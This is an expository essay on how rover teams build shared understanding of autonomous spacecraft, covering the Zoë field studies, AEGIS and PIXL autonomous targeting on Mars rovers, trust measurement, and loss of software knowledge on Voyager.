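In *Robot-Proxy Grounding*, a doctoral thesis about people who work with distant rovers, Stubbs (2008) applies a theory by the psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues that people build common ground in two steps. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. A listener told that John is going on vacation might ask "John Green or John Smith?", and the two continue until they believe they understand each other well enough for their purpose. A rover that only returns data completes the first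 step but never checks whether anyone understood.

Clark divides common ground into the background knowledge that partners bring, the current state of their task, and the events so far. Stubbs adds the robot's own state, such as which sensors work, and its context, meaning its surroundings. People can leave much of this unsaid with each other because they have similar bodies and senses.

Two people can sound as if they share a mental model when they don't. Stubbs interviewed museum employees who looked after a small rover that visitors sent to examine rocks. Two of them agreed that it was intelligent. One said this was because it did exactly what it was told, while the other had watched it scan for a rock and find its way there. If a visitor aimed the rover slightly wrong, the first employee would probably expect it to miss the rock, and the second would expect it to correct its course.

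A team can also work with many partial models that fit together. A driver doesn't need to know how a spectrometer works, and a geologist doesn't need to know how the motors are heated. Their models only have to agree on the points where one person's work depends on another's, such as when the drive will end and which way the rover will be facing. Someone also has to notice when a question needs knowledge from two people who haven't spoken to each other.

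### Working through Spirit and Opportunity

Three researchers wrote ethnographies of the teams that ran the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004. They watched the teams at work over long periods and interviewed their members.

Zara Mirmalek observed the first months of the mission at JPL, when staff lived by the local time of their rover. *Making Time on Mars* (2020) describes the extra work this took, including informal workarounds when the tools for keeping Martian time failed. A sol is longer than an Earth day, so a shift that started at noon would start around midnight 18 days later. Staff needed the time at a rover's landing site to predict whether the rover was awake or in sunlight, and the two sites were on opposite sides of the planet. Some staff wore mechanical watches that a watchmaker had adjusted to run slow.

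William Clancey, a computer scientist who studies work practices, also watched the scientists at JPL. In *Working on Mars* (2012), he argues that they felt more like they were doing fieldwork on Mars than commanding a machine. One geologist told him he worked out where the rover should go by imagining himself standing in the scene and drawing on his experience of similar places on Earth.

The sociologist Janet Vertesi spent about two years with the mission later in the decade. Her article (2012) and book (2015), both called *Seeing Like a Rover*, describe how team members reasoned with images and with their own bodies. They held out their arms to imitate the rover's arm, or turned their heads and shoulders as its camera mast would turn. After Spirit's wheels churned up pale soil at a place called Tyrone, a scientist adjusted the colours in the images until the soil separated into two distinct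 materials. Colleagues who had seen a single pale patch could then plan observations of both.

These practices make a prediction visible to other people. A colleague who sees an outstretched arm can object that the rover's elbow doesn't bend that way. The practices work best for questions about reach, view and terrain. Feeling close to a rover does not make a prediction accurate. One team member told Vertesi that their wrist stopped moving while they were gardening, at about the time one of Spirit's wheels jammed. The three books describe how people formed expectations but don't measure how often those expectations were right.

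### Zoë in the Atacama Desert

*Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007) examines a team whose rover began to make some scientific choices itself. The four-wheeled, solar-powered rover, Zoë, looked for signs of life in Chile's Atacama Desert, partly to develop methods for exploring Mars. Its scientists worked in Pittsburgh and sent plans to engineers in the desert, who interpreted the plans, commanded the rover and sent back the data.

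One researcher watched the scientists while one or two others watched the engineers. The observers kept contact with each other to a minimum so that each would see events as her own group did. According to Stubbs's thesis, they observed for 379 hours in 2004 and 493 in 2005. The researchers then searched their notes, along with emails and rover plans, for errors and misunderstandings, and counted those that arose because the scientists and the rover lacked mutual knowledge. They found 57 such problems in two weeks of operations in 2004 and 91 in 23 days in 2005, or about four a day in both years.

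| Period | What Zoë did by itself | What the scientists mainly struggled to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Recorded its own state and detected obstacles and some failures, but engineers often drove it by hand | What the rover had done, and in what surroundings |
| 2005, regular operations | Drove between chosen places and avoided obstacles | Exactly what the rover had done, and where |
| 2005, with science software | Also decided when to examine the ground more closely | Why the rover had or had not done so |

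An episode from 2004 shows the first kind of difficulty. Zoë had an instrument under its body that made biological molecules glow. In one image, nearly half the area glowed, and the scientists couldn't tell whether they had found life or the camera had failed. They took almost a day to conclude that sunlight had caused the glow. Someone standing beside the rover might have seen this at once.

After that season, the engineers began sending a daily report of what the rover had done and which actions had failed. This helped, but the planning tool, the printed plan and the rover's own records gave different figures for how far the rover had travelled, so the scientists took the distance from the report.

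The scientists also had trouble predicting where an instrument would point. They wanted the rover to plough a trench and then photograph it from above. On the third day of the 2005 season, they learned that the trench was 20 centimetres wide, half the width they had assumed. They also worked out that a camera position of zero put the middle of the instrument's box, not its lens, at the centre of the rover. An engineer had suggested settings of 170 and −70 without giving units, and the group could only guess that he meant millimetres. One scientist on the project described the difficulty of writing plans as "thinking in numbers instead of in reality". Spirit's team had used their bodies to work through such spatial problems, but Zoë's scientists would not have learned from a gesture where the lens was inside its box.

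### From what happened to why

The science software introduced in 2005 let Zoë take quick images as it drove to check for signs of chlorophyll. If one looked promising, the rover could follow up with a full set of images. On five days, the scientists discussed why it wasn't following up when they thought it should. They knew what the rover had done but not why, so they examined how strong the signals were, checked the time of day in case sunlight had interfered, and asked an engineer how the software decided whether to follow up.

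Stubbs reports that the problems related to autonomy shifted almost entirely from missing context to a lack of insight into the rover's decisions. Problems of the latter kind generally took more days to resolve. With some qualifications, this supports the claim that greater autonomy changes what people need to know.

The scientists' questions depended on what the rover was deciding. In regular operations in 2005, Zoë drove itself much better than in 2004, but the scientists still mostly asked what it had done. They began to ask why it had acted as it did when the software chose which observations to make. A team used to autonomous driving may therefore be unprepared for a planner that chooses among activities.

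The scientists did not know, as the engineers in the desert did, that water on the rocks and sunlight under the rover sometimes interfered with the follow-ups. They also did not know that the software rounded the numbers in their commands, which caused more follow-ups to be missed. Knowing the decision rule would have explained some cases, but for others the scientists needed to know about the ground beneath the rover that day.

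The study followed one rover, and other things besides its autonomy changed between the seasons. The engineers had started sending reports that supplied much of the missing context, and the scientists had more experience. The science software was also new, and new software tends to raise questions. The study gives good evidence that a team can have both kinds of problem, but weaker evidence that autonomy alone caused the change.

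### When the plan leaves out the reason

The engineers also misunderstood the scientists, because they often did not know why the scientists wanted something. On the fourth day of the 2005 season, the scientists defined a standard sampling unit, in which the rover would take full fluorescence images at both ends of a 180-metre drive and quicker ones on the way. They wanted to repeat it identically in many places, so half a unit was of no use to them.

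The planning software had no way to mark the actions in a sampling unit as a group. The term appeared in the written plans, but the observers did not record an engineer using it until the 16th day. On the 17th, the engineers were behind schedule. One argued for skipping the whole unit because the scientists saw no value in an incomplete one. Another asked where he had read this. When the first engineer wasn't sure, the second decided to carry out the second half of the unit and see whether the scientists objected. The scientists declared the result invalid. Invalid sampling units accounted for 10 of the 201 instances of problems that Stubbs counted that year.

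These engineers understood English and could have asked the scientists what they meant, whereas an onboard planner can use only the constraints in its plan. Perseverance's team can express some of this intent by making one activity depend on another or combining several observations into one onboard activity. But someone first has to recognise that the observations belong together, which Zoë's scientists thought they had already made clear.

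### A stand-in for the rover

As a remedy, Stubbs proposed a robot proxy, which is software on the ground that models the rover and checks a plan while the user is still writing it. The real rover can't take part in a conversation, so the proxy responds in its place by accepting an action or pointing out a problem. The user revises the plan until it passes.

In the first experiment, 36 participants, most with a background in computer science, used a simulated rover to uncover three fragments of a buried tablet. For each fragment they chose one of five plans, only one of which would work. Half of the participants could get feedback from the proxy up to twice per fragment before sending a plan. The proxy showed them a scale drawing of the rover, the fragment and the area the instrument would cover.

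| Measure | With the proxy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the participant sent a correct plan | 91% | 59% |
| Average score on a quiz about the rover | 54% | 45% |
| Rating of their own effectiveness, from 1 to 5 | 3.82 | 3.08 |
| Feeling of collaborating with the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 2.28 |

The difference in quiz scores was not statistically significant. *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks* (Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh, 2008) nevertheless lists more accurate mental models among the benefits of the proxy. The thesis results support that claim only weakly. Participants with higher quiz scores tended to need fewer attempts, but the proxy group was already ahead on the first fragment, before it had much chance to learn, so the drawing may simply have let people spot a bad plan.

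The second experiment tested prediction more directly. Sixteen robotics students wrote their own plans for photographing three rocks with two instruments. After committing to each plan, but before seeing the images, they predicted how much of the rock each image would show, whether the images would overlap, and how far the rover would end up from the rock. The eight students with the proxy predicted coverage and overlap significantly better than the eight without it. They also sent fewer plans and captured more of the rock with one of the instruments. Seven of them correctly identified the life on every rock, compared with five of those without the proxy, but this difference was not significant.

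The proxy showed its users directly when images did not overlap enough, so their better predictions of overlap are unsurprising. Their predictions about the rock are stronger evidence, because the software did not have the rock's location and users had to combine its display with a map. But they made these predictions with the proxy's help, and the experiment did not test whether their predictions would still have been better after they stopped using it.

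Participants in both experiments worked alone, so the results don't show what a proxy does for a team. The simulated rover also carried out its commands in a fixed order, so participants never had to predict a change of plan. To keep the task short in the second experiment, Stubbs switched off the functions for grouping actions and naming targets. They were meant to prevent failures like the half-finished sampling unit, but their value remains untested.

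Perseverance's ground scheduler and simulator already serve part of a proxy's purpose by showing operators a likely schedule before uplink. Operators can use them to check whether activities fit, but not whether the constraints express what a scientist wanted.

### People who carry knowledge between groups

On the Mars rovers, people do much of this checking. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (Chan, Argueta and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews of 45 to 90 minutes with ten people who had worked on Curiosity, six of whom had also worked on Perseverance. The researchers wanted to know how staff express what they intend a plan to achieve, so that future operators could convey such intentions to autonomous spacecraft.

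The researchers found that the intent took shape gradually, as scientists and engineers went back and forth over what was wanted and what was possible. Some people translated between the two groups, updated colleagues who had been away, or reminded everyone of the limits. One described running between rooms to catch important news and, when the team worked remotely, listening to four video calls at once. The missions created coordinating roles for this work months after operations began, once the need became clear.

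Seven of the ten interviewees had held coordinating roles, so the interviews may overstate how much depends on coordinators. Chan, Kim and colleagues (2024) followed up in *Soft Skills for Hard Missions* by watching Perseverance's team for five sols. Five researchers logged 1,085 pieces of behaviour, mostly conversation, from about 45 people. They sorted 585 of these into 19 kinds and discarded the rest as irrelevant.

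Several of these kinds had not appeared in the interviews. One was the "Black Box Opener", who explains to colleagues how a particular machine or algorithm works. Such explanations can connect partial mental models. For example, a scientist who learns from a thermal engineer why the arm needs warming can ask for a later start without learning all the heating rules. Chan and colleagues don't report how often this happened or whether listeners made better predictions afterwards. By then, they had moved their focus from autonomous spacecraft to the design of human teams.

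Software also helps rover teams maintain common ground. In *COCPIT*, Deliz, Connell and colleagues describe the shared planning tool that Perseverance's team uses from sites across North America and Europe. Several people can edit the plan at once and see how each change affects the whole. Scientists can record the purpose of an activity next to its settings, which would have helped Zoë's engineers. Analysts reading returned data use the same timeline as the planners to see what the rover was meant to be doing. A red line on the timeline marks the current time on Mars.

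### Sharing a model of a rover that replans

These practices developed around rovers that mostly carried out commands people had written. With an onboard planner, two people can read the same plan and expect the rover to do different things that sol. The red line on the timeline still shows the correct time, but the rover may not be doing the activity shown there.

Much of the old practice should still work because people still decide what each activity contains, while Perseverance's planner determines when activities run and whether they fit in the schedule. A geologist can judge from an image which side of a rock to photograph, and an engineer can use an arm gesture to discuss whether the rover can reach it. Neither method will show whether a late drive will push the photograph out of the schedule, because that depends on the planner's search through priorities, energy and heating times,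 which people can't act out with gestures.

Negotiating a plan may carry over better if the team also discusses new questions. Scientists and engineers already discuss which observations matter most. To use a planner, they also need to agree on what should happen if only some observations fit, and whether half of a set is worth having. Perseverance's team practised writing such constraints before the planner entered service. The harder task is to keep the reasons for these choices available to the people who read the data, since a list of priorities doesn't record why one observation ranked above another.

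Based on experience with Zoë, Stubbs suggests that team members need more consistent mental models of an autonomous robot than of a simple device. If a scientist thinks that the planner always drops the lowest-priority activity first and an engineer knows that it doesn't, they may agree on a ranking for incompatible reasons. But a team of over 150 people can't all become planner specialists. A more realistic aim is for everyone to know a few rules and for specialists to know the rest.

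None of these studies observed a team working with Perseverance's planner in control. The five-day observation took place about two years after the rover's operations began, so around early 2023, months before the planner took over that October. In their own accounts of what happened next, the engineers don't describe how a scientist and an engineer settle a disagreement about a missing observation, or say whether the coordinators' work has changed.

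They also do not show whether people in different roles now expect the same thing from the rover. To find out, a researcher could ask a scientist, a driver and a power engineer separately for their predictions and compare the answers. The three could agree and still be wrong, because people who rely on the same ground simulation can share its errors, such as its pessimistic estimate of the battery's charge.

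## Scientists' trust in autonomous targeting on Mars rovers

After most drives, the science teams of Curiosity and Perseverance let software called AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) choose a rock to study, and they find out later which one it chose. JPL first sent AEGIS to Mars in 2009. The scientists' regular use of it suggests that they trust it, but doesn't show that they can predict what it will do.

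Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when she can't be sure of the result. Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski, in *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, use a similar definition from Lee and See, which also requires that the person has something to lose. Understanding is a mental model accurate enough to predict what the system will do. Reliability is how often the system does what it should, whatever anyone believes about it. Use is what people do with the system.

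Trust, understanding and reliability can each exist without the others. A scientist may trust AEGIS to choose targets after every drive without knowing how it ranks rocks. Another may know the ranking rules well but refuse to use AEGIS on sandy ground, where she expects it to pick soil. Software can also be reliable before anyone trusts it. AEGIS may have chosen rocks as well on its first day aboard Curiosity as it did months later, when the team first let it fire the laser.

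People also use unreliable systems. Before AEGIS, Curiosity's team sometimes had the rover finish a drive and then fire its laser at a preset angle, without knowing what was there. In JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017), Raymond Francis, the lead engineer for AEGIS on Curiosity, says this "blind" targeting hit soil half the time. The team did it anyway because the rover would otherwise have been waiting for commands.

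### How AEGIS chooses a rock

Curiosity's ChemCam instrument fires a laser at rocks up to seven metres away and identifies their chemical elements from the light of the vapour. It measures a spot less than a millimetre wide, so someone has to aim it. Francis and Estlin (2018), in *Automating Science on Mars*, explain that images of the rover's new surroundings reach Earth only shortly before the next day's planning. AEGIS aims the instrument in the meantime:

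1. The rover photographs the ground in a direction the team chose in advance.
2. An algorithm called Rockster finds sharp changes in brightness, joins these edges across small gaps, and keeps the ones that form closed outlines.
3. AEGIS measures the size, brightness, shape and position of each outlined object.
4. It discards objects that are unsafe to target or outside limits set by the team, such as rocks beyond the laser's range.
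5. It ranks the remaining objects by a profile that the scientists set, for example "large and dark".
6. It points the instrument at the top-ranked object, and the rover takes the measurements the team specified.

Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues, in *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*, give the formula for the ranking on Opportunity, which used at most two features:

**score = a₁ × first feature + b × a₂ × second feature**

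Scientists set a₁ and a₂ to +1 to prefer high values or −1 to prefer low ones. The weight b, between 0 and 1, determines how much the second feature counts. In this invented example, they ask for large, dark rocks and set b to 0.5.

| Object | Size | Measured brightness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slab | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Boulder | 0.7 | 0.2 | **0.60** |
| Pebble | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

In this example, AEGIS scores darker targets higher and selects the boulder. But if the slab, the palest of the three targets, lies in shadow and its brightness measures only 0.4, its score rises to 0.70 and AEGIS selects the slab instead. Estlin and colleagues acknowledge that shadows affect the brightness measurement.

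A scientist can therefore know the formula AEGIS uses to rank rocks without knowing which rock it will choose. She can predict where the camera will point, what the profile favours and which measurement will follow. On Opportunity, she also knew how long AEGIS could take, because the team set a deadline and reserved the time, power and memory beforehand. Any surprise from AEGIS was confined to its slot in the plan, whereas Perseverance's onboard planner can rearrange much of a sol's activities.

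A scientist learns from the returned data what was in front of the rover, how the scene was lit and which objects Rockster outlined. Opportunity, however, sent back only the positions of up to ten targets, without their outlines, so scientists couldn't tell exactly what AEGIS had measured at each position.

Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024) report in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* that Perseverance's usual profile favours pale bedrock. Where there is no bedrock and the loose rocks are few, small or dark, AEGIS may choose a patch of pale soil between them. Soil isn't what the scientists wanted most, so this choice can look like a fault until someone explains that AEGIS followed its profile.

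AEGIS sometimes selects no target. After one autonomous drive, Perseverance stopped on a slope with its camera facing west and the Sun in the picture. AEGIS found few targets and rejected them all because it could not estimate their distances well enough. The team then pointed the camera away from the west for the rest of that series of drives. An observation can also be lost if the rover moves its wheels or arm after AEGIS has chosen a target, because the safety checks no longer apply and the software won't use the target. Operators who know this can avoid scheduling such a movement.

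### From Opportunity to Perseverance

AEGIS has spread from an aging rover's camera to the main rock-analysing lasers of two newer rovers.

| Rover and instrument | Introduction | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity, panoramic camera | Uploaded December 2009, first complete run March 2010 | 16 runs in the developers' first account |
| Curiosity, ChemCam | Installed October 2015, in regular use from May 2016 | 54 uses by June 2017, 596 targets by 11 May 2026 |
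| Perseverance, SuperCam | First used by the operations team on 24 May 2022 | 170 targets by 25 September 2024, 293 by 11 May 2026 |

The totals for May 2026 come from JPL's page on the project. (The page dates the first use on Perseverance to sol 442, which Francis and colleagues count as the last test.)

On Opportunity, AEGIS did well when there were rocks to find. In at least nine of the 16 runs it detected between seven and ten rocks, with no more than one false detection. It was much less dependable in five runs where the image showed mainly soil. In two of these it correctly found nothing, but in the other three it made 19 false detections and found one real rock. Ten of the 19 were features in the rover's wheel tracks, which were in view because a drive had stopped early.

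*AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reports that AEGIS, used on the Curiosity rover, selected the most desired type of material more than 93% of the time over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without intelligent targeting. JPL gives lower figures for the first four years of use, more than 86% against less than 20%. Even over this much longer and presumably more varied route, AEGIS was at least four times as likely as blind targeting to hit the preferred material.

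Perseverance's team came to depend on AEGIS even more during long drives. Between sols 1092 and 1175, the rover travelled 2.44 kilometres under 48 plans, 45 of which used AEGIS. AEGIS chose half of the 112 laser targets in that period, and people chose the other half. In 12 plans, AEGIS chose every target. The 2024 paper describes soil picks as a small minority but gives no success rate to compare with Curiosity's.

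### Who decides whether a target is correct

These success rates depend on what counts as a good target. For Opportunity, the developers reported whether each detection was a rock. That tests how well Rockster detects rocks, but a detected rock may not be the kind scientists want. The Curiosity figure uses a stricter standard because a target counts as a success only if it is made of the material the scientists specified.

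The summary of the 2017 result omits who classified the targets and whether they knew which ones AEGIS had chosen. AEGIS developers and members of the ChemCam team, which used the software's results, helped write the paper. They were well qualified to recognise bedrock, but an independent check would make the reported success rate more convincing.

The baseline, aiming without looking, is also easy to beat, and it doesn't show how AEGIS compares with a geologist. A geologist can't see the image in time to choose a target, but she could mark her preferred rock afterwards without being told which one AEGIS had picked. Comparing the two choices would show how much science the team gives up by letting software choose.

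A target of the right material may teach scientists little, while a target of the wrong material can be valuable by chance. JPL credits AEGIS with several notable targets, including one on sol 1612 with the most chlorine ChemCam had ever measured. Such finds show that the extra measurements can matter, but AEGIS ranks rocks by appearance and could not look for chlorine.

### Why scientists adopted it

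The best-supported explanation for AEGIS's appeal to scientists is that it uses time that would otherwise be wasted. According to JPL, ChemCam's average rate rose from 255 to 311 laser shots per sol after AEGIS came into use. (JPL calls this a 25% increase, but it is 22%.) The explanation also fits Francis and colleagues' report that scientists on Perseverance usually include AEGIS after a drive unless energy is very limited or another activity needs the time.

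AEGIS can also correct small aiming errors when people have chosen the target themselves, so that the laser hits a narrow mineral vein. Francis and Estlin report that this improved the aim in every run up to March 2018. But it takes extra time, and according to JPL the team needed it only twice in the first year. The same scientists used the software far more often where it filled an idle period, so how often they used each function reflects how much they needed it as well as how much they trusted it.

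A poor choice also does little harm. If AEGIS picks soil, the scientists still get a soil measurement, which they sometimes request anyway. This probably made AEGIS easier to accept, but the effect is hard to separate from that of using idle time, since most AEGIS runs have both advantages. Poor choices may also do more harm as scientists rely more on the results. According to JPL, measurements of AEGIS targets once showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry Perseverance's team was looking for, and the team moved on without using a sampling cycle. If the targets had been unrepresentative, the team might have left a good site.

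Scientists may want AEGIS to follow their preferences without wanting to adjust it every day. They choose the standard profile's preferences and can ask for a different kind of rock on every run, but this control seems less important than one might expect. When Perseverance's team began using AEGIS in May 2022, the software had only standard settings, and adjustable ones came more than eight months later. Experience then showed that one profile could work for long periods.

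AEGIS also had advocates on the science teams. The Planetary Society's *Raymond Francis* describes Francis as both the lead engineer for AEGIS and a member of Curiosity's science operations staff, and he later became deputy chief of science operations on Perseverance. An engineer in that position can explain a strange choice of target the same day and learn what scientists dislike. This probably helped adoption, but every rover team that adopted AEGIS had such people, so there is no case without them for comparison. Their involvement also means that much of what outsiders know about the adoption comes from people who worked to bring it about.

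### The case for caution

A mission manager has to consider whether autonomous targeting could damage the hardware, as well as whether it will choose uninteresting rocks. Sunlight can damage the telescope that focuses the laser, and the laser can damage the rover. AEGIS provides some extra measurements each week, but a single bad command could permanently disable an instrument. A 93% success rate at choosing rocks doesn't measure how often the software would do something dangerous.

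The missions set conditions on autonomous targeting that reflect this reasoning. Opportunity's software review board examined the test plans, procedures and results before it approved the upload. By then, the developers had written 348 tests of individual functions and run the software on 246 images from Mars. On Curiosity, AEGIS first ran under supervision in a series of trials, and the team gave it more authority in stages until it could aim and fire the laser. On Perseverance, AEGIS avoids targets too close to the Sun or the rover, and separate flight software blocks unsafe commands from any source.

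According to JPL, no AEGIS command on Perseverance has triggered that second layer. If each of the 293 targets were an independent trial, we could be 95% confident only that the trigger rate is below about 1%. That is a good reason to keep the second layer, no matter how much the scientists trust the first.

Caution about autonomous targeting can also lead to fewer observations. Francis and Estlin wrote in 2018 that Perseverance would have AEGIS from the start of its work on Mars. SuperCam began measuring rocks on sol 12, but the operations team first used AEGIS on sol 449. At the rate it worked over the next two years, AEGIS would have selected about 90 targets during that wait. The true loss was probably smaller if the rover drove less in those months, and reasons other than safety may have contributed to the delay.

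### PIXL's adaptive sampling

Perseverance has another instrument that autonomously selects targets for closer study. PIXL, an X-ray spectrometer on the rover's arm, maps the chemistry of a fingernail-sized patch of rock. A common scan measures 2,337 points for ten seconds each and takes about ten hours, usually overnight. *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues, 2024) describes software that measures promising points for another 30 seconds, which brings the total to 40 seconds and doubles the signal-to-noise ratio at those points.

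At each point, the software reduces the X-ray spectrum to 22 numbers, roughly one for each element of interest, and compares them with rules the team has sent. Most rules use the same test, in which **r** is the rule's list of 22 numbers, **p** is the measured list and β is a threshold:

**(r · p) / (|r| |p|) > β**

The left side is larger when the two lists have more similar proportions. The team obtained most of the rules by machine learning from earlier scans. Some are easy to interpret, such as the chromium rule, which gives by far the most weight to the chromium signal. But the rule for carbonates, minerals that can record past contact with water, spreads its weight over many elements, and Lawson and colleagues call it "somewhat inscrutable".

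PIXL's software reports that the instrument stayed longer at a point, but not which rule caused this. The team identifies the rule by running each one separately on Earth. Before using a new set of rules, the team can also test it in simulation on old scans, because the simulation reproduces exactly where PIXL stayed longer on Mars. Scientists can therefore have good reason to trust a rule they can't interpret, as long as new rocks resemble those they tested it on.

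PIXL's choice of a point counts as correct if detailed analysis on Earth finds more of the target material there than a set threshold. The chromium rule caught 126 of 128 such points, and the phosphate rule 54 of 58. The carbonate rule caught only 68 of 556, or 12.2%, and 85 of its 153 long measurements fell on points below the threshold. It did worse partly because PIXL can't detect carbon directly, and partly because the scientists' estimates of carbonate use separate readings from two detectors, which the onboard software adds together.

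A poor choice wastes even less time than it does with AEGIS. The usual allowance of 45 long measurements takes 22.5 minutes, which could otherwise extend the scan by only about 6%. But each chosen point uses one of the 45, which may leave none for a better point later. On sol 865, the software used its whole allowance before the scan was half finished. It then passed over three zirconium-rich points that would have triggered another rule. Like Perseverance's planner, it commits to early choices without information about what will come later.

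The extra measurements removed several false detections of trace elements in rare minerals but made no difference for carbonates, which were plentiful in the rocks. Lawson and colleagues suggest that the rover could spend less time on carbonates under future rules. Scientists can make that decision from the rule's results without working out what its 22 numbers mean.

### What trust ratings measure

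If researchers asked scientists directly how much they trust AEGIS, the answers would be hard to interpret, as an experiment with astronaut scheduling software shows. Marquez and colleagues trained 31 people to use Playbook, a tool that lets astronauts arrange their own day. Some participants placed 24 activities in a nearly empty schedule, and others rearranged a schedule that was mostly full. Playbook marked any activity that broke a constraint. After nine trials, participants filled in one questionnaire about trust and another about usability.

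They trusted Playbook highly, with an average rating of 5.94 out of 7. The ratings showed no significant link to people's general tendency to trust automation, their workload or their scheduling experience. They did rise with every aspect of usability that Marquez and colleagues report:

| Aspect of usability | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 0.69 |
| Dependability | 0.67 |
| Efficiency | 0.64 |
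| Stimulation | 0.59 |
| Novelty | 0.51 |
| Perspicuity (how clear and easy to learn it seemed) | 0.41 |

Perspicuity is the closest of these measures to understanding, and it had the weakest correlation. The statistics cover only about 29 people, so the ranking of the correlations might change in a larger study. More importantly, perspicuity is also an opinion. Someone can find a tool clear and still predict its behavior wrongly, like the pilots who were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge.

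The correlation doesn't show that better usability caused more trust, because people who enjoyed the session may have given high marks on both questionnaires. Playbook worked reliably throughout, so the experiment, like JPL's Neptune study, could not show whether people would have noticed a fault. Marquez and colleagues recommend usability as a way to encourage appropriate trust, but a pleasant display would make trust less appropriate if it raised trust in faulty software as much as in sound software.

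A high trust rating for AEGIS could therefore reflect accurate knowledge, a good record, an easy planning form or a helpful colleague. To test understanding, researchers could show scientists photographs and profiles from past runs, including the nearly 900 AEGIS targets recorded by the two newer rovers, and ask them to mark the target they think AEGIS chose. The test should include scenes with only soil, deep shadows or the Sun in view, because a scientist who believes AEGIS simply picks the best rock would do well on easy scenes.

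## Loss of knowledge about onboard software on decades-long missions

Scientists who have learned how AEGIS behaves may leave the mission while the software is still running. Voyager's engineers face an extreme form of this problem because NASA launched the two probes in 1977 and many of their designers have died. Teams can lose knowledge on newer missions too. The operators of SOHO, a solar observatory run by NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), lost contact with it less than three years after launch, partly because they had unknowingly disabled part of its safe mode.

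### Four ways to lose knowledge

The most obvious way to lose knowledge of onboard software is for people to leave. In Gizmodo's *Keeping Voyager Alive*, the project scientist Linda Spilker recalls that after the Neptune flyby the mission expected the probes to last only a few more years, and many engineers and scientists moved on. Matsumoto (2016), one of the mission's fault-protection engineers, writes in *Voyager Interstellar Mission* that the staff shrank from around 50 in 1990 to the equivalent of about 12 full-time people. Roeder (2024) reports in *Termination Shock* that the team had no flight-software engineers when a computer on Voyager 1 failed in 2023.

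Documents also disappear. Hackaday's *The Computers of Voyager* (2024) describes a request to JPL for a technical paper that seemed essential to understanding the computers. JPL's archives had no copy, and the Voyager engineers had never heard of the paper but were keen to read it. A document that has become wrong is more dangerous than a missing one because people are less likely to notice the problem. SOHO's operators found this when a procedure kept its old name after someone had changed what it did.

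People also forget behaviour they rarely see. Javaux argued that pilots forget conditions they seldom meet, and a spacecraft team may not meet a given condition for decades. In early 2024, Voyager 1's team prepared a tiny program that only confirms that a computer is running. Nobody had touched this program for more than 30 years, and old memos contained warnings to leave it alone. Roeder reports that the team found handwritten instructions for writing it and felt more confident after finding a typed version.

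Finally, operators' mental models become outdated as the spacecraft changes. Since 1998, a faulty decoder on Voyager 2 has sometimes added an unwanted power command to the one the team sent. The first time, the extra command switched off part of the radio and cut off communication for two and a half days. Even an operator who knew the original manuals thoroughly would not have predicted this. Deliberate changes can have a similar effect. Years of switching off equipment altered how Voyager 1's fault protection responded in October 2024, and NASA (2025) planned to shut off another science instrument on each probe in 2026.

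Different kinds of lost knowledge need different remedies. A retired engineer may be able to supply the information from a missing document, but she remembers the spacecraft as it was when she left, before any later software changes.

### Three computers and one simulator

Each Voyager divides its work among three computer systems. During the planetary flybys, the team tested changes on a laboratory copy of the hardware. According to Matsumoto, the copy's ageing parts failed too often, people who could repair it became hard to find, and the team abandoned it around 1990. By 2016 the team could simulate only one of the three systems.

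| Computer system | What it does | Simulator in 2016 | Later problem on Voyager 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer command | Runs command sequences and fault protection | Yes | Unexpected change of transmitter, 2024 |
| Attitude control | Keeps the antenna pointed at Earth | No | Garbled telemetry, 2022 |
| Flight data | Collects data and prepares it for transmission | No | Unreadable data, 2023 |

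The team made almost all its software changes in the command computer because it could test them there. The problems of 2022 and 2023 arose in the two systems the team could not simulate.

### Garbled attitude data in 2022

In May 2022, JPL's *Engineers Investigating NASA's Voyager 1 Telemetry Data* reported that readouts from the attitude-control system did not match what was happening onboard. Voyager 1 was otherwise working normally. According to Inverse's *Distant Traveller*, the team could tell that the readouts were wrong because the radio signal stayed strong and steady, so the antenna had to be pointing at Earth, and because fault protection had not reacted to any problem.

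The engineers then had to find the source of the false data. Business Insider reports that they searched decades-old manuals and had only some of the spacecraft's documentation. In August they found that the attitude-control system had started sending its telemetry through a computer that had stopped working years earlier, which had corrupted the data (JPL, *Engineers Solve Data Glitch on NASA's Voyager 1*, 2022). The team had known that the computer no longer worked, but not that telemetry was passing through it again.

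The repair was a single command to use the working computer instead. The team had no attitude-control simulator on which to test it, but *NASA solves Voyager 1 data glitch mystery, but finds another* describes the command as low-risk. Readable telemetry returned, which confirmed that the team had found the source of the corruption but did not explain why the system had changed its route. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, said the team would read out the system's entire memory to look for the cause.

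### Rebuilding the flight data software, 2023–2024

Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data on 14 November 2023, although it still received commands and its radio signal still reached Earth. Engineers suspected the flight data computer, which packages all the data. Neither switching between main and backup hardware nor a restart helped. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* attributes part of the delay in finding a solution to documents whose writers had not anticipated such problems. The team therefore needed time to work out what a new command might do.

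JPL assembled a group of specialists from across the laboratory and brought at least two people out of retirement, one of whom had joined the project before launch. The computer has ten programs for formatting data, and the group hoped that one of them would avoid the damage. A similar approach had worked on Voyager 2 in 2010. This time, the software that normally changes programs was too damaged to run, so the engineers would have to bypass it and write directly into the computer's memory. Earlier teams had avoided doing this since launch, and archived memos showed how much they feared it, but the engineers saw no alternative.

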